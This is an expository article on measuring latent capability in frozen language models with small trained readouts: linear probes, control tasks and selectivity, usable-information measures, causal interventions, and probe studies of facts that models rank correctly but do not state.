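# Latent capability in frozen pretrained models and the small trained readouts that elicit it

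## What a frozen model and a trained readout are

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, a long and expensive run in which a developer adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can then freeze the model, which means leaving its weights unchanged, and train a small part to attach to it. This part may be a single weighted sum of numbers the model computes internally, or one extra vector in each layer. Sometimes a model that gets a task wrong when simply asked will get it right with only a few thousand trained numbers attached.

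In such a case, the capability may have been in the model all along but not used in its answers, or it may have come from the training examples, with the frozen model only providing input to the trained part. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Much depends on what kind of part the researchers trained and where in the model it sits.

### From text to answer

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each position in the text by a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step, which works on one position at a time. Both add their result to the vector already there. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly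 simplified, the vector after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Δ_attention + Δ_feed-forward

This vector is the activation, or hidden state, of layer ℓ at that position. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studies Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 1.72 billion weights, 28 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers each. Researchers usually look at the activation at the last input position. Attention only reaches backwards, so only this position has access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains.

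After the last layer comes the model's own output layer. It multiplies the final activation by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each token, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. For a question whose answer is YES or NO, the step shrinks to a single number, which Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, write as

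m = u · h_L

Here h_L is the final activation (after a normalisation step), u is the YES row of the matrix minus the NO row, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The number m is the logit margin. If decoding is restricted to these two words, the output is YES when m is positive and NO when it is negative. Whatever the layers have computed about the question can therefore affect the answer only through the component of h_L along one direction in a 2,048-dimensional space (for Qwen3-1.7B), with a cut-off at zero.

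The simplest way to give a model a task is to prompt it, which means describing the task in the input. The model's default behaviour is its output when prompted, with nothing trained. The main alternative is fine-tuning, which continues training on examples of the task. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. It often works well, but it is a poor way to find out what the model could do beforehand, because the model being tested is no longer the original. Adding small trained parts around a frozen model keeps the original weights separate from the newly trained ones.

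### The linear probe

The smallest such part is a linear probe. It takes one activation h and computes

score = w · h + b

p = σ(score) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The list w holds one weight for each entry of the activation, and b is a single number. The sigmoid function σ maps any score to a number between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of 2 becomes about 0.88. A probe on Qwen3-1.7B has 2,049 trained numbers.

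To train the readout, researchers run the frozen model on labelled inputs and store the activation at a chosen layer and position. They then adjust w and b until p is high for inputs with a positive label and low for the others. No error signal flows back into the model. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applies such readouts, called probes, to image networks. It compares them to thermometers, because a probe has its own parameters but must not disturb what it measures. Its probes handle any number of classes by using softmax in place of the sigmoid. The fitting problem is convex, so a negative result cannot be due to training getting stuck in a poor local solution.

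A typical probe needs roughly a thousand labelled examples. Villuri and colleagues used a probe to judge whether a candidate conclusion follows from a set of premises. They used 30 logical structures, each in 20 topical versions, and paired every true conclusion with a corrupted one, which makes 1,200 trials. They trained the probe on 29 structures (1,160 trials), tested it on the 40 trials of the remaining structure, and repeated this with each structure held out in turn. Success on the test trials therefore cannot come from training on the same argument pattern. A probe with more trained weights than examples, as on Qwen3-1.7B, can also fit its training set by chance. Villuri and colleagues limited this by penalising large weights. Other researchers retrain the probe on random labels to measure how much it can memorise.

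Researchers often report the quality of a probe as its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two valid conclusions score 2.0 and 0.3, and two invalid ones score 0.9 and −0.5. Of the four pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one scores higher in all but one (0.3 against 0.9), so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

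AUC does not depend on the cut-off. Adding 3 to all four scores leaves the AUC at 0.75, but a classifier that labels a conclusion "valid" whenever its score is positive now labels all four valid, and its accuracy drops from three in four to two in four.

### How far a trained part reaches into the model

A readout takes a model's activations as input and produces an answer without changing anything the model computes. Linear probes are one kind, but readouts can be much stronger. *Your representations are in the network* (Dukler, Achille and colleagues, 2023) describes small attention modules attached to the layers of frozen image models. Each module takes in a whole layer and learns how much weight to give its parts. On one large model, a module is 1.3% of the model's size. The paper argues that linear probes often fail because they lack "extraction capacity", even though the frozen model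 already contains what the task needs. But a readout with more capacity can also do more of the task itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, reports the concern from earlier work that a complex probe may infer features the network never uses. No readout can recover details of the input that the activations no longer contain.

A trained interface consists of a small input layer before the frozen model and a small readout after it. The input layer converts data such as bit strings or robot sensor values into vectors of the width the model uses. The frozen layers process these vectors, and the readout converts the result into an answer. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) used this design with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but also trained the position embeddings and normalisation parameters, so the model was not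 entirely frozen. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) uses a stricter version, with a linear layer on either side of a few middle layers of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. Its smallest form trains 113,000 parameters.

The interface has more influence than a readout because it controls what the frozen layers receive. But if both its layers are linear, it can compute only weighted sums. It cannot compute on its own whether two bits differ, because no weighted sum with a cut-off gives the right answer for all four combinations of bits. The frozen layers have to do any such computation.

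A shift adapter changes the activations inside the model. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, define it as one trained vector per layer, added to the activation at every position of every input. On Qwen2.5-1.5B it has about 40,000 numbers, fewer than Bektursun's interface, even though it acts deeper inside the model. The vector is the same for every input, but its effect can vary because later layers process the sum of the vector and an activation that depends on the input. The adapter can move the model into another mode of operation, but, as Gröger and colleagues emphasize, the frozen model computes every difference between the answers to two inputs.

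LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, removes that restriction. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and train an addition to it:

h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is small, often 8 or less. A 2,048 × 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million entries, while B and A together have 32,768 at rank 8. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. LoRA adds BAx, which depends on the input x, so it can install new responses to particular inputs, including facts.

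Gröger and colleagues count 9.2 million trained parameters in a rank-8 LoRA on Qwen2.5-1.5B. As the rank grows, LoRA approaches full fine-tuning. The model is also frozen in a weaker sense than it is with a readout. Training leaves W₀ unchanged, but a user can then permanently add BA to it and run the sum as an ordinary, different model.

### Decoding, computing and performing

Reports of hidden capability often fail to separate three claims. In the logic task, the most modest is that a readout can decode the verdict from the activations. As a statement about information alone, this is nearly trivial, because the premises and candidate conclusion in the input text already determine the verdict. The layers can't add information, but they put it in a more usable form. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw code. The code holds at least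 as much information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to react.

The claim that information can be decoded from a model is therefore substantial only if the decoder is limited. Villuri and colleagues limit it to a linear observer. They say a model "knows" the verdict at a layer to the degree that this observer can predict it from the activation there, and "expresses" the verdict to the degree that it can be predicted from the model's answer. A linear probe is trained separately from the model, and even very high accuracy is no evidence that the model uses the information. Belinkov treats this as a main weakness of the method. If a probe fails, the information may be missing or present in a form the probe cannot detect.

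A further claim is that the frozen model's layers perform part of the task, turning the premises and conclusion into something closer to a verdict. Bektursun distinguishes reusing features from reusing computation, and takes the simplicity of a linear interface as evidence that computation is being reused. That argument needs a comparison with an untrained network, since random layers can be useful too. Alain and Bengio put probes on an image network before any training and found that its random layers alone cut the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. To credit pretraining, researchers have to show that the pretrained weights do better than random ones in the same architecture.

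The strongest claim is that the model can perform the whole task, taking in the text and producing the right word from its own output layer. A probe cannot establish this, because the probe performs the last step. A shift adapter or a LoRA can establish it, but strictly only for the modified model. Whether the modification was small enough to credit the original model with the success is open to dispute.

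### Elicitation and teaching

That dispute is about elicitation, which brings out a capability the model already holds, and teaching, which uses training to add one it lacks. A capability is latent if the model holds it but does not show it by default. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why elicitation and teaching are hard to tell apart from outside. A latent capability and a missing one can produce the same score before training, and in both cases accuracy can rise as the training data grows. The researchers argue that the difference matters in practice because someone with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a latent capability, whereas teaching a missing one takes more resources.

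The phrase "already holds" is imprecise, because a language model gives almost every string of words some probability above zero and so, strictly, can already produce nearly anything. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, instead use "accessible support", the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. A solution that turns up once in a hundred attempts may already be in this set, in which case training that makes it common is elicitation. They call training that extends the set capability creation. They acknowledge that the boundary of the set depends on the budget.

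Donoway and colleagues instead measure how much predictive structure training adds to the weights, and the two approaches can disagree. For example, a probe might decode a fact that the model would not output in any practical number of samples, but does output after a very slight adjustment. Li and Liu's criterion seems to classify this as creation, since the answer was out of reach before, while it looks like elicitation by Donoway and colleagues' measure because the training had to supply so little.

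Gröger and colleagues propose a test that does not require sampling. They count a capability as the base model's own if a constant vector per layer is enough to produce it on inputs never seen in training, and as memorised if the gain holds only for the training items. Success on new inputs is not sufficient evidence, because training can also teach a new capability that generalises. The conclusion therefore depends on the constant vector being too simple to teach the capability. But 40,000 trained numbers can store a fair amount of information, so other researchers also count the parameters and bits needed to produce a capability.

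## Telling what the model encodes from what the probe learns

Part-of-speech tagging means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. In the late 2010s, researchers often used it to test what language models had learned about grammar. They trained probes to predict each word's tag from the model's activation at that word, and the probes were very accurate. But the activation might only identify the word, and the probe might learn from its training examples that "dog" is usually a noun. In that case, the grammatical knowledge would be in the probe.

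*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how well a probe can do through its own learning. The experiments used ELMo, a 2018 language model that reads a sentence in both directions and produces a vector for each word that depends on its context. The data came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-annotated English text with 45 part-of-speech tags and about 40,000 training sentences.

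### Control tasks and selectivity

For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, chosen so that each tag stayed about as common as in the real data. If "dog" got the adverb tag, every "dog" in the corpus counted as an adverb, whatever the sentence. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognising the word from its activation and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

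Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, here with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and the MLP 97.3%. On the random tags, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the MLP 92.8%, so their selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5 points. The MLP's 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar, because the same probe did almost as well on arbitrary labels. The linear probe's result is better evidence, although its 71.2% on the random tags shows that it also memorised a lot.

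Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised its way to a high score. But Hewitt and Liang found that the MLP often labelled words such as "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. This led them to suspect that the MLP had learned its own distinction by combining separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun".

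Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it left selectivity at 4.1. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, an MLP scored 92.3% and a simpler bilinear probe 89.0%. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the simpler probe cannot extract some of ELMo's syntactic information. However, the MLP's selectivity on this task was −0.7, meaning that it learned the random rule slightly better than the grammar.

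### Comparing with an untrained network

A control task keeps the activations and randomises the labels. A random-representation baseline instead keeps the real labels and replaces the trained network with one that has random weights. Hewitt and Liang's baseline was only partly random, because it passed ELMo's trained, context-independent word embeddings through an untrained recurrent network.

| Activations | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | MLP: accuracy | MLP: selectivity |
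|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Hewitt and Liang argue that selectivity reveals a difference between ELMo's second layer and the untrained network that accuracy does not. By accuracy alone, pretraining seems to have added almost nothing, and with an MLP the untrained network scores slightly higher than the second layer. But words are harder to recognise from the second layer's activations than from the untrained network's, so a probe that does equally well on the second layer must be relying less on word identity. By the same argument, the second layer may represent parts of speech better than the first, even though probes on it are 0.6 points less accurate.

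The baseline is strong partly because most words have one usual tag. Predicting grammatical dependencies requires more context. On that task, a bilinear probe scored 79.9% on the untrained network and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer. Researchers have since made the same comparison for whole frozen transformers.

### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a probe should be simple. They take probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between the tag T and the activation R:

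I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The mutual information between the tag T and the activation R is H(T) − H(T | R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before anyone sees the activation and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average log loss is at least as large as H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best one they can train. On this view, asking whether the activation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task is a "false dichotomy".

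The same mathematics also casts doubt on probing as a whole. By the data-processing inequality, a model's layers cannot add information to their input. If, in addition, no two sentences produce the same activations, which Pimentel and colleagues regard as a mild assumption, a sentence can in principle be reconstructed from its activations. The activations then hold exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text, and the same would be true in a network with random weights. A sufficiently powerful probe can recover anything computable from the input, so its success is no evidence of what pretraining achieved.

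Pimentel and colleagues therefore called for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. They also measured how much an activation reveals beyond the word's identity. They estimated that BERT, an early transformer from Google, carried more information about part-of-speech tags than the word-identity control in only five of eleven languages. For dependency labels, it carried more in all eleven, but by at most 12%. They concluded that tagging is a poor probing task because words are seldom ambiguous. They disagree with Hewitt and Liang more about what a probe measures than about how to check it. Belinkov notes that later work found the two kinds of control almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments.

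### Information that a limited observer can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the kind of definition that Pimentel and colleagues wanted. Its example is an intercepted coded message. In Shannon's theory, the encrypted text is as informative about the enemy's plans as the decrypted text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But only the decrypted text is useful to any real reader.

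Their measure, V-information, starts from a set V of predictors that the observer is allowed to use, for example all linear probes. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can achieve on the label Y when given X, and H_V(Y | ∅) the lowest it can achieve with no input. Then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Suppose the input is two random bits and the label is 1 when they differ. Without the input, the best prediction is 50%, and the loss is 1 bit. A linear probe on the two bits can do no better, so the V-information is zero, while the Shannon information is 1 bit. If a layer computes whether the bits differ and writes the result into its activation, a linear probe on that activation gets the full bit of V-information. Xu and colleagues say that computation can create usable information, in violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024)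 says, more carefully, that nothing is violated, because the inequality still holds for Shannon information.

This answers the objection, but it makes every claim relative to V. If V contains all possible functions, V-information reduces to Shannon information and, as *Conditional probing* (2021) points out, two representations are equally useful whenever each can be converted into the other. The claim that a model encodes grammatical number is therefore incomplete without a specified class of readouts. The right class depends on the purpose. Linear probes are a sensible class for estimating what an outsider could extract with little effort. To estimate what the model's next layer can use, the relevant class is the set of functions that layer can compute, and a linear probe is only a rough substitute.

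V-information also doesn't remove the need for controls. A linear probe on ELMo's activations predicts 71.2% of Hewitt and Liang's random tags, so the activations contain a good deal of linearly usable information about them. ELMo never computed those tags, but its activations make the words recognisable, and the words determine the tags. *Conditional probing* offers a partial remedy. It gives the probe a baseline representation together with the layer's activation, then the same baseline with zeros in place of the activation, and counts only the difference in performance. With plain word embeddings as the baseline, this removes much of what word identity alone can explain. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses V-information outside probing to put different comparisons on a common scale of usable bits.

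### Control tasks also measure the representation

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found evidence against this while testing an alternative to probes. They placed up to 200 trained vectors, called a prefix, in front of the input to a frozen 117-million-parameter GPT-2 and took the label from the model's own output layer. A prefix changes what the frozen layers compute, so it is not a readout.

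On part-of-speech tags, the prefix reached 94.3% accuracy, an MLP probe 94.0% and a linear probe 89.6%. With GPT-2's weights reset to random values, the prefix fell to 13.1%, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the MLP still reached 47.9% and the linear probe 38.8%. By this test, the prefix learns the least by itself. But on the pretrained model, the prefix also scored 74.5% on a control task with random tags. Its selectivity, the gap between its accuracy on the real and control tasks, was therefore the lowest of the three at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe.

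To resolve the contradiction, Li and colleagues also ran the control task on the random model. Compared with the pretrained model, accuracy dropped from 74.5% to 7.7% for the prefix, from 69.6% to 45.7% for the MLP and from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear probe. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the model's weights as well as the probe's ability to memorise. This is probably because a probe has to recognise a word before it can look up its random tag, and pretrained activations make words easier to recognise. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers already depended on this effect.

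Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation. It remains a useful check on how much word identity could contribute to a particular score, but it is a poor way to rank probing methods. The random-weights test is also limited, because a prefix works through the network's layers, and Li and colleagues suggest that noise in a random network may prevent it from learning. A prefix's failure on random weights doesn't prove that it only extracts what the pretrained model already encodes.

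### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Even a result that passes every control shows only that the information is available. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example. The property was therefore useless for the models' task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the activations.

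To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output. One method, amnesic probing, removes the direction w that a linear probe has found:

h′ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

After this step, w · h′ is zero for every input, so that probe always gives the same answer. Other directions may still carry the property, so researchers usually train a new probe and repeat the removal several times. If the model then gets worse at its own task, the removed information probably mattered for that task. Belinkov reports that Elazar and colleagues, who developed the method, removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model and found that performance did not always drop much, even when a probe had predicted the property accurately.

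Unchanged performance after a property is removed doesn't prove that the model ignores that property, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. The model may hold a second copy of the information or compute the same output another way. A drop in performance can also mislead if the removal damaged something else.

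Researchers can also alter the information instead of removing it. Giulianelli and colleagues, also in Belinkov's review, used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations. The model became better at matching verbs to their subjects, which suggests that it was using the information the probe had found. Activation patching copies part of an activation from one run into another. For example, a researcher might copy the component along the probe's direction from a sentence about "the keys" into the same sentence about "the key". If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", that component is enough to influence the verb, whereas removal tests whether the model depends on the information. Neither method fully explains the mechanism. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention can affect several features at once or work through pathways the model does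 not normally use.

A negative probe result is weaker evidence than a positive one. It shows only that a particular class of readout, trained on a particular amount of data, did not find the property at the layer and position tested. Barez and colleagues say that low probe accuracy is not enough to conclude that a property is not encoded. A stronger probe may succeed, but it may have learned the task itself instead of reading the property from the model. To address this, Voita and Titov measured both the probe's accuracy and the number of bits needed to learn the labels.

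### Controls in work from 2026

Barez and colleagues list control-task baselines first in their standards for probing research. They also ask for the simplest adequate probe, a causal test, and results across several random seeds and data splits. But the original control task suits properties of single words, and Belinkov wrote that it was unclear how to apply the task to whole sentences. In recent studies, researchers have had to identify for themselves what a probe could exploit.

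In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied activations from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out steps before it answers. They copied one activation at a time into a run where the same model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then trained a linear probe to predict this outcome from the activation. Across 25 reasoning tasks, the probe's mean AUC was 0.84 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The study combines probing with a causal test, because the probe's labels are based on how each activation affected the model's output.

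The probe could have used position as a shortcut, since activations from early in the reasoning produce the right answer more often. One control gave every position a fixed random label. The other shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. On Llama, the control probes reached AUCs of 0.62 and 0.55, well below the original probe's 0.84, so the original probe must have picked up more than position.

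One task also shows that a failed probe proves little. On causal judgement questions, Qwen's probe scored 0.52, close to guessing. But the model always picked its most likely next token, so the activation and the question together fully determined whether the answer would be right. The probe's failure means only that training did not find one weighted sum that works across questions.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) applies the idea to contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. A probe that separates suspected questions from unseen ones might detect memorisation or just differences in topic and style. Braun therefore requires a control with random labels and another that uses the strongest classifier trained on surface differences in the text. The full method also subtracts a placebo baseline, which estimates how such differences affect probe accuracy from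 layer to layer.

This correction was very noisy on real models. In four tests on deliberately contaminated models, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the chance distribution used for the significance test. The one result that had looked significant went from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745 once Braun accounted for this noise, and the method detected no contamination even in models known to be contaminated. Selectivity also subtracts one estimated score from another, so a small selectivity means little without error estimates for both scores.

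## Facts a model ranks correctly but does not state

Researchers usually test whether a language model knows a fact by asking it a question and marking the answer, which can change with the wording of the question or the method of choosing tokens. A model that answers "NYC" may also reject "New York City". In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) instead collected many candidate answers to each question and measured how well different scores ranked the correct ones above the incorrect ones. Some scores came from the model's output probabilities, and one from a linear probe on its activations. If the probe ranks answers better than the output probabilities do, the activations may contain facts that the outputs do not show.

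### Knowledge as a share of correctly ordered pairs

Let S(q, a) be the score that some method gives to answer a for question q. Gekhman and colleagues pair every correct candidate with every incorrect one and define

K_q = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score) / (all pairs)

Suppose a question has two correct and three incorrect candidate answers, which makes six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. A probe that ranks five of the pairs correctly has K_q = 5/6, or about 0.83. If the output probabilities rank three correctly, their K_q is 1/2, the same as guessing. The relative gap is (5/6 − 1/2) / (1/2), or about 67%. The full measure, K, averages K_q over different phrasings of the question. A stricter version, K*, is 1 if every pair is ranked correctly and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0 for both methods.

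*Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work that traced much of the reported accuracy of correctness probes to superficial patterns in the questions. K_q works like an AUC computed within a single question, so a probe can't raise its score just by learning which questions are easy. All the candidates it compares answer the same question.

An external scorer may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal scorer may also use the model's activations. *Inside-Out* defines a model as having hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal scorer achieves a higher average K than every external scorer, by a statistically significant margin. No experiment can test every external scorer, so in practice the comparison is with the best of a few.

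### The comparison on 1,700 questions

Gekhman and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used about 1,700 questions on four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. Questions about these relations have one clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question, they collected the model's greedy answer, generated by always choosing the most likely next token, and 1,000 randomly sampled answers. They added the correct answer from the dataset for the 64% of questions where it was missing. A second language model judged whether each answer was correct, with accuracy above 99% when checked against human labels. To save computing power, they used only one phrasing of each question.

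They compared three external scorers:

- the probability of generating the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
- P(True), the probability that the model labels the answer correct when a new prompt shows it the question and the answer

The internal scorer was a linear probe on the activation after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding. For each question, they used that correct answer and one wrong answer, which they got from the model by sampling more randomly. They chose questions the model could answer because a probe trained on correct answers to familiar questions and wrong answers to unfamiliar ones might only learn to detect familiarity. They took the wrong answers from the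 model because invented ones are often improbable, so the probe might learn probability instead of correctness. They did not test whether either problem would have occurred. Halving the training set made little difference.

The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and relation, and every difference from the best external scorer was statistically significant. The average relative gap was 40%, but it ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that differences in training data, training methods or architecture may explain this variation. They did not test models with more than 9 billion weights.

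One question for Gemma was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Candidate answer | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
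| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks the two correct answers above the other four candidates, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it would reject all six. Like AUC, K measures only the ranking.

### Correct answers that never appear in a thousand samples

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues could still test the probe on these questions because they had added the correct answer by hand. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this answer above every incorrect candidate although the model had never generated it. Under stricter conditions, which also exclude questions where the model produced the answer in another wording, the figure was 7.2%, or about one in eight of the questions with no correct sample. Luck is unlikely to explain this result. For the spouse relation, the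 reported totals imply over 200 candidates per question, so a random ranking would put the correct one first less than 1% of the time.

Failing to sample a correct answer does not show that a model's weights lack the fact. If 1,000 independent samples contain no correct answer, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the chance of one on any single attempt is below about 0.3%, but this bound applies only to the model's output under the prompt used.

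The probe alone does little to make such facts usable. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of questions correctly on average. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest output probability raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%. The probe reached 32.0% when correct answers missing from the samples were added, but this requires already knowing the answers.

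Letting a model reason in writing before it answers can bring out facts that direct sampling misses. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. They used the same four relations and a second set of factual questions, and measured the share of questions with at least one correct answer in up to 100 samples. Reasoning raised this share for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

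Most of these questions need no chain of deductions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the four relations was 45.7% without reasoning and 55.4% when its reasoning was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, so some of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation, whatever the text contains. Much of the rest came from related facts that the model wrote down before answering. The experiment shows that sampling with reasoning switched off can miss facts a model is able to state. It used different models from those in *Inside-Out*, so whether reasoning would recover the particular answers the probe ranked first remains untested.

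### Recognising an answer and producing it

The probe has an advantage over generation because it receives a candidate answer and only has to recognise it, whereas generation has to find the answer among all possible strings. People likewise recognise many names they cannot recall. Comparing the probe with generation alone would therefore confound the gap between recognition and production with the gap between activations and outputs.

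P(True) is the main control for the difference between recognising and generating an answer because, like the trained readout, it judges an answer that is already in the prompt. It beat both generation scores for every model and relation, so these models can verify answers that they are unlikely to generate. The reported 40% gap is measured against the best external scorer, which was always P(True), so the gap remains when both methods only have to recognise the answer.

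The probe also learns from 4,000 labelled answers, while the external scorers use no labels. Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training set. For questions about spouses, they also made sure that no one named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. The probe therefore could not have learned from its labels who makes the Volvo B58. For the same reason, the kind of memorisation that selectivity measures is less of a concern here.

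Using labels to set a better cut-off would not help the external scorers either, since K ignores the cut-off. But labels can also teach a probe which features accompany correct answers. Every correct answer in the training set matched the dataset's spelling exactly, and the answers added by hand at test time also came from the dataset. A probe could therefore have learned to favour a certain style of name. Gekhman and colleagues do not report a classifier trained on the answer text alone, although Villuri and colleagues found that ten surface features of answers can match or beat probes on new data. A classifier trained on the three external scores with the same labels would also have been a fairer comparison. Without these comparisons, it is unclear how much of the 40% is factual knowledge that only the activations reveal.

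A different kind of experiment supports the broader claim that models store facts they often fail to state. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without using activations or training anything. They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it when given the original passage up to the answer. They count it as known if the model can usually answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. A direct question might ask where Oasis played its first gig, and the reverse question would ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

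The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning. Some of this difference arises because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but counts as known only if it succeeds on all four questions. The original passage may also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues selected facts that were hard to guess.

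Calderon and colleagues' comparison of question formats is less open to this objection. When models had to produce the answer, nearly all of them found reverse questions harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. In multiple choice, the reverse questions were no harder, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. The models could recognise the link in both directions but had more trouble producing it in reverse. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through activations. On this view, when a probe succeeds where a particular prompt failed, a better prompt might do as well as the probe.

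None of these experiments checked that the facts were in the training data. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did, using OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. For entities that appear only once in that text, the 7-billion-weight model answered 54% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while a linear probe scored 84%. Ye and colleagues caution that the two figures are not directly comparable. Guessing gives 25% on the questions, whereas the probe only has to separate correct from incorrect answers. A probe can also detect that an answer is wrong without information about the right one, which is why *Inside-Out* ranks all the candidates for a question. In the 32-billion-weight model, the probe still scored 84% but accuracy on the questions rose to 68%, so the larger model stated more of the facts in its training data.

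### Estimating economic statistics from activations

Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, a Bank of England working paper, compared estimates from a linear readout with the figures that models write. Their data covered 3,142 US counties, 1,986 US listed companies and regions in the UK, Germany and the EU. They gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and recorded the number it wrote next. They also trained a ridge regression (a linear probe that outputs a number and is trained with a penalty on large weights) on the activation at the last token of the prompt, in layer 25 of 32.

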